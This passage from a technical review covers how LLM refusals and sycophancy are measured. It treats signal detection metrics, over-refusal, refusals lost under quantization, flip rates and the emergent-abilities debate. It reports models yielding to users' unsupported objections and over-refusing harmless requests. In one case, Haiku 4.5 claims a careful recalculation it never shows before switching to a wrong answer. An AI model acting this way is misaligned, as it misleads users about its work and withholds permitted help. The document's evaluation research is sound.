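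*RefusalBench* used Youden's J (H − F) to measure how well refusals followed the level of risk. A model that refuses 90% of the prompts at every level of risk has a high refusal rate but a J of zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more prompts than its predecessor, but its J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting dual-use prompts.

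Unlike d′, Youden's J changes when the threshold moves. In the worked example, it falls from 0.85 to 0.78 although d′ is almost constant. J therefore ranks models by discrimination and threshold combined, which suits someone who has to use a model as it is. It cannot show whether a model with a low J needs better discrimination or just a different threshold. Of the refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% received the same reason code. *RefusalBench* attributes this pattern to the whole service through which users reach the models rather than to their weights, so Claude's results may also reflect something other than the model.

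A high J is also meaningful only to the extent that the labels are sound. All the prompts describe plausible research tasks, and the tiers follow official lists of dangerous organisms and toxins, so people may reasonably disagree about which prompts a model should refuse.

Binary labels also hide differences in how often models give partial answers. At the dual-use level, 9 of the 18 frontier models often hedged but still helped, for example by adding a warning to a partial answer. A count of refusals treats such a reply as a full answer. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sorted replies to 876 harmful requests into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Qwen3 8B refused 92.5% of the requests and Gemma 3 12B refused 78.5%, a gap of 14 percentage points. But Qwen gave partial answers in 6.5% of cases and Gemma in 14.4%. Counting partial answers as refusals would have raised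 the rates to 99.0% and 92.9% and reduced the gap to 6 points.

Clarifying questions pose a similar problem because, as Gupta and Tanwisuth note, standard evaluations often score them as refusals. They labeled clarifying questions, limited safe help and several other kinds of reply separately, and found that the system prompt changed how often each kind appeared. To calculate d′ and c, however, they still had to treat everything except a refusal as a single category.

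### The refusal margin

Signal detection theory infers the evidence of harm from counts. If a model's probabilities are available, a tester can measure how strongly it leans towards refusing a particular request. The refusal margin is

m = log p(refusal | request) − log p(compliant reply | request)

If the model refuses whenever m is positive, and the margins on both sets of requests are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, then d′ is the difference between the two average margins divided by σ, and the criterion c is the midpoint between those averages divided by σ, with its sign reversed. Raising every margin by the same amount therefore lowers c and leaves d′ unchanged. If σ were 2 nats in the worked example, the average margins would start at about +3.3 nats for harmful requests and −2.6 for harmless ones, and raising every margin by 0.85 would produce the update that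 makes the model refuse more of both. Random noise, as in the second section, would instead widen both distributions and lower d′.

The value of m depends on the wording of the two replies. A model that nearly always answers may still give a particular 100-word answer a far lower probability than a short stock apology, because the model's probability is spread over many acceptable answers. So m can be positive even if the model rarely refuses. Changes in m for a fixed pair of replies are easier to interpret than m itself. Some studies compare only the first tokens of the replies, which is simpler but assumes that the first token determines the rest of the reply.

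Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, use the refusal margin to study why safety training makes models refuse harmless requests that sound risky. This can happen even when the training data pair such requests with helpful answers. The explanation concerns gradients, which determine how each training example changes the model's weights. For a small training step on harmful requests, the refusal margin on a harmless request changes by approximately

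change in m ≈ η × (g_refuse · ḡ − g_help · ḡ)

Here η is the step size and ḡ is the average gradient from the harmful requests, which teaches the model to refuse them. For the harmless request, g_refuse is the gradient that would teach the model to refuse, and g_help is the gradient that would teach it to answer. Each dot product measures how much two gradients point in the same direction. If the first dot product is 5, the second is 2 and η is 0.01, the margin rises by 0.03 nats.

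A change this small will rarely alter a reply. But if the imbalance persists over hundreds of steps, the margin can change a lot before the refusal rate changes at all. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Chen and colleagues found that the gradients from harmful requests closely resembled one another and were more similar to the gradients for refusing a risky-sounding harmless request than to those for answering it. The formula covers only what the harmful examples contribute, and the harmless examples in the training data push the margin back down.

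Chen and colleagues therefore changed the training so that updates from harmless requests that sound risky no longer overlap with the main directions of the refusal updates. They also trained the model to represent these requests and harmful ones more differently. Together, the two changes improved over-refusal scores by up to 14.03% and safety scores by up to 1.20% over the next-best method. A model that improved on both would have a higher d′, not just a higher c, but the two largest gains may come from different models.

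### Borderline requests

Like other close decisions, refusals with margins near zero should flip easily. Larsen tested for this kind of instability by sending each of the 876 harmful requests to each of four models 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different labels across the 20 runs.

This count is sensitive to rare exceptions, because one differing reply out of 20 makes a request unstable. If each reply has a 2% chance of departing from the model's usual label, the request will count as unstable 33% of the time with 20 replies, but only 10% of the time with five. Larsen also reports the share of replies that carry a request's most common label, which averaged 94–97%. That is high enough to keep the overall refusal rate fairly steady. With 876 requests, its standard deviation between single runs should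 be at most about 0.8 percentage points, even for the least stable models.

The number of unstable requests generally rose with temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, labels differed across five seeds for 5.1% of requests under greedy decoding and 23.6% at temperature 1. A single reply matched the most common label 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommends one reply per request for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, and more at higher ones.

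Greedy decoding should give identical replies apart from rounding effects, so some of the differences in labels may come from the judge. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 81 requests received different labels under greedy decoding, and Larsen attributes at least 9 of them to judge noise alone. Across all 20 replies, Llama's share of unstable requests was 27.3% with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge and 32% with Llama 3.1 70B. A judge that mislabelled a random 1% of replies would make 18% of perfectly stable requests look unstable after 20 replies. Real judging errors probably cluster on ambiguous replies and so affect fewer requests, but they could still account for a substantial part of the unstable requests.

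The unstable requests were concentrated where it is unclear whether a model should refuse. Under a stricter standard, which counts a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies agree, Llama was unstable on 89% of requests involving copyright, 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen assigned these categories by keyword, so they are approximate. Requests that the models answered more often were also less stable. Part of that relationship is automatic, because when a model usually refuses a request, each additional answer reduces the agreement among its replies.

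### Changed labels with and without a changed rate

Kaya examined how such borderline cases affect comparisons between a model and its compressed copies. The study tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters in two settings designed to put their refusals under pressure. A judge labelled whether each reply fulfilled the request.

Repeating the first test with unchanged weights gave exactly the same text. Storing the weights in 8 bits changed the label for 9.6% of the requests in Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% in Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% in Qwen3-4B. The share of harmful replies moved by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, respectively, and none of the shifts was statistically significant. The changes in the two directions largely cancelled out, as they do in tests of accuracy.

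The 4-bit copies changed about twice as many labels. In the first setting, the two less stable models had almost the same number of changes among 562 requests:

| 4-bit copy | Became harmful | Stopped being harmful | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68 | 33 | +6.2 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52 | 52 | 0.0 points |

Only Qwen became significantly more likely to give a harmful reply. When the models sampled their replies instead, two runs of the original Llama disagreed on 18.9% of labels, and a run of the original disagreed with a run of the 4-bit copy on 19.4%. Compression therefore added little to the disagreement that sampling already caused in Llama's labels.

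In the second setting, the 4-bit Llama did change, in the opposite direction from Qwen. It complied with 34.8% of the harmful requests, down from 45.0%, and refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in a similar style, up from 9.5%. If every unfulfilled harmful request counts as a refusal, these rates imply that d′ was about 1.4 both before and after, while c fell from 0.59 to 0.32. The 4-bit copy refused more readily but was no better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. The comparison on harmless requests was exploratory and used only 210 of them, so the finding about separation is less certain than the finding that the copy refused more readily.

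Kaya then tested whether any error of the same size in the weights would have the same effect. Six random errors produced an average shift of +0.4 points in Qwen and −1.1 in Llama, neither clearly different from zero. Reversing the sign of the actual rounding error reversed the direction of the estimated shift in both models. The shifts thus came from the particular pattern of rounding, which differs between compressed copies.

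The estimated size of the shift also depended on the threshold for calling a reply harmful. Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand and estimated that Qwen's share of harmful replies had risen by 19.4 points, three times the judge's estimate, though the interval was wide, at 6 to 33 points. Many of the disagreements involved replies that had reached the length limit. The judge usually counted a reply as harmful only if the harmful content appeared in the text, whereas Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it. The share rose under both sets of labels.

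### Weakly held refusals and sudden losses

Kaya, Razan and Shivam (2026) found in *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization* that the refusals with the smallest margins were the ones that flipped. They compared random noise in the weights with real 4-bit rounding and measured margins at the first token of the reply. Real rounding flipped more answers than the noise model predicted. A common shift could again explain the extra flips, and Kaya's results show that rounding can cause one.

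*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* uses margins to explain why refusals sometimes disappear abruptly. The KV cache holds a model's intermediate results for earlier tokens, and operators quantize it to save memory. The paper reports the share of original refusals that turned into compliant replies in 11 models. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals with a 3-bit cache and 91.8% with a 2-bit cache. Other models began to fail at much higher precision. Qwen-2.5-7B was already losing refusals at 6 bits and lost 90.3% at 4 bits.

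The study attributes the sudden losses to narrow refusal margins. If many refusals have similar, small margins, they all fail at about the same level of noise, whereas refusals with widely varying margins fail gradually as noise increases. The argument is sound in direction, but zero-mean noise alone cannot account for Gemma's figures, because it flips at most half of the refusals, however strong it is. Going from 3 bits to 2 makes the rounding steps 2.3 times as large. For refusals with equal margins, the noise model predicts that this would raise the loss from 0.8% to about 15%. A loss of 91.8% requires a systematic shift away from refusing or a general breakdown of the model. Gemma's ability to predict text collapsed at the same point, so the judge may have counted some broken replies as compliant.

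In another model, Yi-1.5-9B, a 2-bit cache clearly damaged more than the threshold for refusing. The model lost 54.9% of its refusals of unsafe requests, while its refusals of safe requests rose from 2.0% to 85.2%. Someone who measured only the second rate would have concluded that the model had become extremely cautious.

Perplexity, the usual check on compression, was not a reliable sign of lost refusals. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals although its perplexity rose by only 3%. According to the study, refusals depend on a few directions in the model's internal state that carry little of the total signal, so rounding errors there are large relative to the signal. Perplexity changes little because it averages over everything the model represents.

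A count of lost refusals leaves out any refusals that the model gained. In Kaya's first setting, the 4-bit Llama turned 52 of its 390 harmless replies (13%) into harmful ones, yet the overall rate did not change. Mistral's 15.2% could likewise overstate the net loss, unless the original model refused so many requests that few new refusals were possible.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports drops in the refusal rate itself, which such offsetting cannot explain. In nine compressed copies, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points, while the quality of ordinary replies improved or stayed within 2 points of the original's. The largest drop was in a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points. A few borderline requests could not produce drops this large.

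Kadadekar and Kaya report different results for Llama-3.2-3B compressed with AWQ. Its refusal rate fell 22.7 points in Kadadekar's test, but it showed no significant shift in Kaya's. The two studies used different requests and different compressed copies, and Kaya's experiments with reversed and random errors suggest that two copies of one model can behave differently even at the same number of bits. Kadadekar's test had no matching set of harmless requests, so its refusal rates cannot show whether the affected copies had become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or only more willing to answer.

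## Answers that change when a user disagrees

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with users because of what they appear to believe, whether or not they give a reason. In the usual test, a scripted user objects to the model's answer and asks again, and the flip rate is the share of answers that change. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which asking "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks.

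### What the flip rate combines

Sometimes a model changes its answer because the user's objection leads it to find a real mistake. Other times it capitulates, dropping an answer it was given no reason to doubt. SycEval, the benchmark that Gupta and colleagues examine, separates corrections from capitulations by comparing the model's answers before and after the objection with a known correct answer.

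Answers can also change by chance, even when the user doesn't object. If a model samples its answers and calls an action acceptable in 70% of draws, two independent answers to the same question will contradict each other 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

Finally, an objection that moves all margins equally flips more answers when more of the questions are close to the decision boundary.

Greedy decoding removes most of the randomness but can hide the effect completely. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model that changes its answer in 20% of samples is still most likely to keep it, so its greedy flip rate is zero.

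### Replays with and without the objection

Huang and Zhang separate these influences in about 760,000 replays with eleven frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each replay consists of a question, an answer already given, one line from the user, and a request to answer again. The control removes only the user's line. The effect of that line is the difference in flip rate (how often the model changes its answer) with and without it.

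Most of the replays use 240 short moral vignettes. In one, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it, and the model has to label this wrong or acceptable. The test measures only whether the verdict changes, because the vignettes have no agreed correct answers.

When the user didn't object, the models repeated their earlier answers more often than they would have if each answer had been drawn independently, but some models still changed many answers. In this control condition, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers on long arithmetic problems. An ordinary flip rate includes changes like these, even though the user's disagreement didn't cause them.

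The flip rate also depends on which answer is replayed. When Huang and Zhang replayed a verdict that a model gave in only a minority of its draws, a confident objection raised the flip rate by 32.5 to 76.8 points in nine of ten models. Most other user lines had a similar effect, because they returned the model to its usual verdict. A tester who samples only one answer will sometimes record an unusual one, and may then mistake the model's return to its usual verdict for deference.

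### Opinions and challenges

In the two main groups of lines, the user either states the opposite verdict (hesitantly, fairly confidently or with certainty) or challenges the answer without stating a verdict, as in "I don't think your answer is right." The table shows, in percentage points, how the fairly confident opinion and the quoted challenge affected four models.

| Model | Stated opinion | Challenge |
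|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Of these four, Sonnet 4.6 looks least sycophantic under the opinion and Sonnet 5 under the challenge. Opinions and challenges also rank the ten models in the main comparison differently. Rankings by the three opinion lines had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with one another, and rankings by the three challenges had an average of 0.88. Between an opinion ranking and a challenge ranking, the average was −0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.21. In a repeat with 80 new vignettes and reworded lines, rankings again agreed much more closely within each group than between the two. The eleventh model, GPT-6 Astra, was added after the main tests were set and changed only 2 of 24,000 answers.

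The two groups differ in tone and stated confidence as well as in whether the user names a verdict, and this experiment does not isolate the effect of any one of these. Gupta and colleagues tested naming on its own by adding a target answer to an objection that had none. This raised the share of replies that matched the user's answer by 14 to 49 percentage points across five combinations of model and task. SycEval had reported that objections made before the model's answer have more effect than objections made after it, but in its two mildest versions, only the earlier objection named an answer. When both named one, the later objection had more effect in three of the five combinations.

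### Close questions and settled ones

To estimate how close each vignette was to a model's boundary, Huang and Zhang drew 21 first answers and computed

u = 1 − |2p − 1|

where p is the share of draws that gave one of the two verdicts. If all 21 agree, u is 0. An even split would give 1. They call an item near the boundary when u is at least 0.35, which requires at least four dissenting draws.

When the user stated a fairly confident opinion, the effect was 39.7 points larger on near-boundary items than on items where all draws agreed (95% interval 34.8 to 44.8). When the user challenged the answer, the effect was 36.5 points larger. The exception was Claude Opus 5, whose answers did not shift at any distance from the boundary. Sonnet 5's answers shifted by 91.7 points on its ten near-boundary items, compared with 25.5 points overall, so someone who asks it one difficult moral question may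 see far more deference than its average score suggests.

If a user's objection shifted every margin by the same amount, it would change more answers near the boundary, so a larger effect there doesn't show that the objection shifts those margins more. The experiment can't show how far each margin moved, because these models are closed and it recorded verdicts rather than logits.

Distance from the boundary explains only part of the effect. Ten of Sonnet 5's 240 items were near the boundary, so they contributed about 3.8 of its 25.5 points (91.7 × 10/240). The items on which all 21 draws agreed moved by only 17.5 points on average, but contributed about 60% of the total because there were so many of them. Items with unanimous draws contributed 53% in GPT-5 mini and 60% in GPT-5.6 Luna, the other two models most affected by opinions. In the vignette about the wound, for example, Sonnet 5 called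 the action acceptable in all 21 draws and again in the control, but called it wrong when the user did.

Some of these items may be less settled than they look, because 21 identical draws are compatible with a probability of up to 13% for the other verdict. Even at 13%, the log-odds margin is 1.9 nats, so a single sentence from the user would have to shift it by more than that to make the other verdict more likely.

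### The effect of the answer format

In the results above, the models replied freely and ended with one line naming their verdict. Huang and Zhang also had the models answer yes or no, or choose between two lettered verdicts. Haiku 4.5's response to the challenge fell from 21.7 points with free replies to 4.2 with yes/no answers. The models' rankings by response to opinions were similar across formats, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.93, but their rankings by response to challenges correlated at only 0.30 to 0.63.

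The format also changed how closely the models' ranking on opinions matched their ranking on challenges. The correlation rose from −0.01 with free replies to 0.47 with lettered choices and 0.65 with yes/no answers. With only ten models, the 0.47 could easily be due to chance. Part of the 0.65 comes from a separate effect, a preference for saying "yes" or for saying "no".

To measure this preference, a tester asks the same question in two opposite ways, for example whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of them. The yes/no bias is

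β = P(yes | "was it wrong?") + P(yes | "was it acceptable?") − 1

A model that considers an action wrong in 80% of draws should say "yes" to the two questions 80% and 20% of the time, which gives a β of 0. If it says "yes" 70% and 10% of the time, β is −0.2, a lean towards "no". This lean shifts the results from the two phrasings by half of β each, in opposite directions. The share of "wrong" verdicts is 70% by the first question and 90% by the second, and averaging them recovers the 80%. The average is only approximate when one of the probabilities is too close to 0 or 1 to shift by the full amount.

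On the moral vignettes, the bias was at most 6.6 points without an objection. An objection usually moved it towards "no", by up to 26.4 points for Sonnet 4.6 when the user claimed to be certain. In that case, a test with a single phrasing would have overstated or understated the change in verdict by about 13 points, depending on the phrasing. The lean towards "no" cannot inflate the number of flips when a flip is a "yes". When Huang and Zhang counted only that phrasing, the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.34. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found a lean towards "no" in an older generation of models, without any pressure and even where "no" meant agreement.

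The bias can have several sources. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten frontier models about twenty moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials, varying the wording of the question, the printed order of the options and their labels. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the bias was −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and the position of the options for −0.21. GPT-5.6 Luna appeared almost unbiased at −0.08. But when the options had neutral labels such as A and B, it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whichever course of action that endorsed. A bias against the word "yes" may have hidden this preference in the ordinary yes/no test.

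A small bias can also result from an easy set of questions. Huang models the probability of endorsing a course of action as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± f) / s))

where θ is the model's own rating of that course on a graded scale, f is the pull of the answer format, and s determines how abruptly the verdict changes. The sign of f depends on which answer the format favours. With f = 0.2 and s = 0.1, a balanced dilemma (θ = 0) gives 88% in one phrasing and 12% in the other. At θ = 0.8, both phrasings give over 99%, and the same pull is invisible. GPT-5.4 mini showed almost no bias although 17 of its 18 dilemmas were near the balance point, so it really was robust. Gemini 3 Flash had only three dilemmas near that point, and the fitted model attributes its low score to settled answers that concealed two sizeable pulls.

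Huang recommends letting the model state its decision in free text and having a second model transcribe it. Two families of judge models agreed on 99.3% of the transcriptions and never assigned opposite verdicts. The median correlation between the resulting stances and the graded ratings was 0.87.

### Questions with a correct answer

A tester can tell whether objections help or harm when the questions have known answers. Huang and Zhang described a short program that repeatedly updates two counters, and asked six of the models whether one counter would end above or below a given value. They compared how often an objection reversed a wrong answer with how often it reversed a right one, after subtracting the reversals seen in the control and those due to the model's tendency to return to its usual answer.

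Sonnet 4.6 reversed wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points after the fairly confident opinion and by 65 after the challenge. The model was apparently checking its work, since it wrote out intermediate values in 15% of control replies and in 70–91% of replies to four of the six civil objections. About nine in ten of those recalculations ended on the correct side. Under a plain flip rate, this behaviour would worsen the model's score.

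When the user stated an opinion, Haiku 4.5 did the reverse, giving up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. When its reply showed no calculation, it switched to the user's answer 98% of the time. In one case, the counter ended at 87 and the question was whether it was above or below 93.5. The model correctly said below, though it wrongly gave the value as 93. After the user disagreed, it announced a careful recalculation, showed none, and answered 94 and "larger". When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the model instead reversed its wrong answers 17.5 points more often than its right ones.

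Sonnet 4.6 checked less reliably when the conversation contained a full but faulty derivation. When challenged, it corrected such derivations in 57% of replies. After adjusting for the controls, this rate was 29 percentage points lower than for wrong results with no working. When a model keeps its answer despite an objection, that answer may therefore be an error that looks well supported.

### When giving way is reasonable

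Most tests count any move towards a user's unsupported objection as a fault. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) argues that such tests show whether a model yields but not why, and treats yielding and resisting as results of the same belief-updating process. On this view, a model that is unsure should give some weight to another opinion.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested how much uncertainty affects whether models switch answers. They sampled seven models' answers to medical, economics and business questions, 100 times per question for six of them and 50 times for GPT-5.4. They call a model certain when all of its samples for a question agree, and they call any switch from such an answer pure sycophancy. After the model had chosen among four options, they offered a fifth, which was always wrong. The table shows the seven models' average rate of switching to it.

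| Questions | All | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 31.3% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 26.6% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 12.6% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 19.2% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

In all four sets, models switched more often on questions they were uncertain about. The gap was largest for Llama 3.3 70B on economics, where it switched on 7.0% of the questions it was certain about and 77.2% of the others. But leaving out the uncertain questions lowers the average switching rates by only 2 to 3 points, so most of the switching in this experiment remains. Similarly, settled items accounted for about half of the switching in the models that Huang and Zhang found most affected. Unanimous samples are also an imperfect sign of certainty, since someone who is 60% confident in an answer may still give it every time.

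Bayes' rule determines how much a model should update when a user disagrees. In log-odds, the new belief is the old one plus the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a user is right 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers. The user's disagreement then lowers the log-odds of the model's answer by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 nats. This reduces a log-odds margin of +0.1 to −0.3, so a rational model that always gives its preferred answer should switch, but it reduces a margin of +4 only to +3.6, so the model should keep its answer.

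If we treat a model's share of draws as its degree of belief, a model that gives its usual verdict on a moral vignette in 17 of 21 draws should reverse only for a user who is right more than 81% of the time. That is a lot to assume about a stranger's opinion, and "right" may not have a clear meaning for these vignettes. The effect of stated confidence is also hard to reconcile with rational updating. Haiku 4.5 moved by 35.6 points when the user was hesitant, 14.4 when fairly confident and 10.8 when certain. In four of the nine models that responded to opinions, the effect did not increase steadily with the user's confidence.

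Other results fit the updating account better. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, attributed the same false claims to different sources. Four frontier models followed an apparently credible source more often than they followed the user, and they followed it more as its stated accuracy rose. The user's opinion had about the same effect when the models were told that the user would never see the answer, which suggests that they were not simply trying to please the user. Still, the models gave an unsupported claim more weight when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

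In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two explanations by measuring probabilities instead of flips. They asked models to estimate things such as how a conversation would end, first with no opinion in the prompt, then with a third party's opinion, and then with the same opinion from the user. For GPT-4o mini, the log-odds moved by 0.40 in total, of which 0.32 already appeared with the third party's opinion. For Llama 3.2 3B, they moved by 0.55, all of it specific to the user. A shift of 0.40 raises a probability of 50% to only 60%, so a flip count would miss it on most questions.

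They also tested whether the final probability fitted the model's other estimates. For an outcome X and evidence E, Bayes' rule gives

P(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) P(not X)]

Suppose the model's estimates are 50% for P(X), 60% for P(E | X) and 30% for P(E | not X). Its estimate of P(X | E) should then be 67%. If that estimate was 75% before the user gave an opinion and 80% afterwards, the opinion increased the error. If it went from 60% to 65%, the opinion reduced the error, but only by accident. Both patterns occurred, so a lower Bayesian error doesn't prove that the model gave the user's opinion a sensible weight. The benchmark value also leaves out the opinion, so using it assumes that the opinion deserves no weight.

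Atwell and colleagues defend a strict standard, under which a shift in a model's stated probability from 70% to 95% is sycophantic if the user offered only an opinion, whatever caused the shift inside the model. The standard is convincing where the user's opinion adds no information the model lacks, as with most public facts, but weaker where the user may know more. Guo and colleagues suggest that a system assisting physicians should be open to correction, while one advising patients should be less ready to change its answers. An answer's closeness to the decision boundary does not settle whether changing it is justified. In the refund example from the first section, two customers with identical cases could receive different decisions because only one complained. Even if each flip were defensible, the system would still fail to treat like cases alike.

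A test can avoid part of this dispute by including real evidence as a separate condition. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model gave up a right answer under pressure alone and how often it corrected a wrong one after reading a reference note. Llama-3.1-8B gave up right answers in 70.5% of cases and corrected wrong ones in 60.7%. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 17.1% and 53.7%. A model can therefore have low sycophancy and still respond reasonably well to evidence. But training a model to resist pressure often reduced both rates. On one set of fact-checking questions, it lowered the rate at which Llama gave up right answers under pressure by 33 percentage points and the rate at which it corrected wrong ones using the note by about 50.

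Shapira and colleagues found a similar trade-off between models. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%. With a reliable source, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions in their comparison were correct. Judged by a sycophancy score alone, Opus 5 would look better, even though it also rejected most of the good advice.

How far a model moves toward a user's view without new evidence can also be measured on a continuous scale. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) removed prompts that contained new evidence, then had judge models estimate how strongly each remaining prompt and its reply supported a claim. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's log-odds on the user's. At a score of 20, a user who moves from 50% to 88% (2 nats) moves the model's reply from 50% to 60% (0.4 nats). Among current flagship models, scores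 in conversation ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, Fable 5's score rose to 19. The slope needs no cut-off between agreeing and disagreeing, but it depends on the prompts. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4 mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash.

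## Pass/fail checks and cut-offs on judge scores

A model often passes a task with several steps only if it gets every step right. For example, someone who asks a model to fill in a ten-field form may have no use for one with only nine correct fields. An all-or-nothing check can turn a small improvement in each step into a large jump in the pass rate. Similarly, when a judge's scores have a cut-off, the size of a measured change depends on where the cut-off lies.

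### Ten steps that must all be right

If each of k steps is right with probability p, and errors in different steps are independent, the pass rate is pᵏ. For ten steps this gives:

| Reliability per step | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 95% raises the pass rate from 35% to 60%. If each step is a choice between a right and a wrong option, the log-odds shift by only 0.75 nats. Raising the reliability from 50% to 60% is a larger improvement in percentage points, but it barely shows up in the check because the pass rate stays below 1%.

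Steps are rarely independent in practice, for example because errors cluster in harder tasks. Suppose each of the ten steps is certain to be right in half of the tasks and has an 80% chance of being right in the other half. The average is still 90% per step, but 55% of tasks pass. If the hard half improves to 90% per step, the average rises to 95% and the pass rate to 67%, a gain of 12 points instead of the 25 with independent steps. In the extreme case, all ten steps succeed or fail together, and the pass rate equals the reliability per step.

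Errors that rarely fall in the same run have the opposite effect. If every ten-step run contains exactly one wrong step, the average reliability per step is 90% and no run passes. If half of the runs contain one wrong step and the rest contain none, the average is 95% and the pass rate is 50%. An average of 90% per step can therefore go with any pass rate from 0% to 90%.

An early error can also make every later step wrong. Suppose each step has a 95% chance of being right if all the earlier ones were, and no chance otherwise. The pass rate is again 60%, but only 76% of all steps are right. A tester who raised 76% to the tenth power would predict a pass rate of 7%. The tester can instead estimate each step's reliability using only runs in which all earlier steps were right. The product of these rates equals the pass rate, whether or not the steps are independent.

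Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, work out how a check that requires every field to be correct delays visible success as models grow. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the fields' error rates. To guarantee the same pass rate on ten fields as on one, each field's error rate has to be ten times smaller. If the error rate falls with model size N in proportion to N^(−α), this takes a model 10^(1/α) times as large, or 100 times as large at α = 0.5.

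### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-studied jumps of this kind are emergent abilities, which smaller language models seem to lack and larger ones have. They worry safety researchers because a dangerous ability could appear in a large model without warning from tests of smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of the reported jumps came from the choice of score.

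Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only an exactly correct answer counted, accuracy on the longer answers rose abruptly with model size. They then scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to be added, deleted or replaced to correct them. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with model size.

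Small test sets made the jumps look sharper. If token errors are independent, a model that gets each token right 30% of the time gets a five-token answer right about 0.24% of the time. On 100 problems, it has a 78% chance of scoring zero and appearing to lack the ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more problems, even the smallest model scored above chance. They acknowledge that token errors are not independent, but accuracy still fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as it would if they were.

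They also examined published results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for over 92% of the abilities that an earlier researcher had marked as emergent. This share would mean less if most BIG-Bench tasks used one of those two scores anyway. They ran a more direct test on Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were public. The models' jumps in multiple-choice accuracy disappeared under the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

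Multiple-choice accuracy places one threshold on each question, at the point where the correct option scores higher than the best wrong option, and does not multiply anything. Average accuracy can still rise gradually if questions cross their thresholds at different model sizes. It jumps only if many questions cross at about the same size, just as refusals disappear abruptly when their margins are similar.

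Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found a turning point in performance that remained when they changed the scoring method. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and repeatedly tested them on twelve datasets during training. They compared performance with training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, rather than with model size. Performance improved from the start on eight datasets. On the other four, which contained exam questions and maths problems in English and Chinese, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose.

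For the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score. The probability stayed flat until about the same loss as in the original analysis, then rose. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but this did not mean that the models had become better at identifying the correct option. With four options, a model that puts 100% on a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% has a score of 0.75. The first model can therefore halve its score just by becoming less confident. LaMDA's smooth Brier scores could partly reflect the same effect.

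Du and colleagues found that performance stayed flat until a turning point, then rose gradually. This contradicts the idea that continuous scores always show steady progress from the start, but it doesn't show that abilities appear all at once. They did not try a continuous score on the maths problems, where marking a long calculation only as right or wrong could contribute to the flat stretch.

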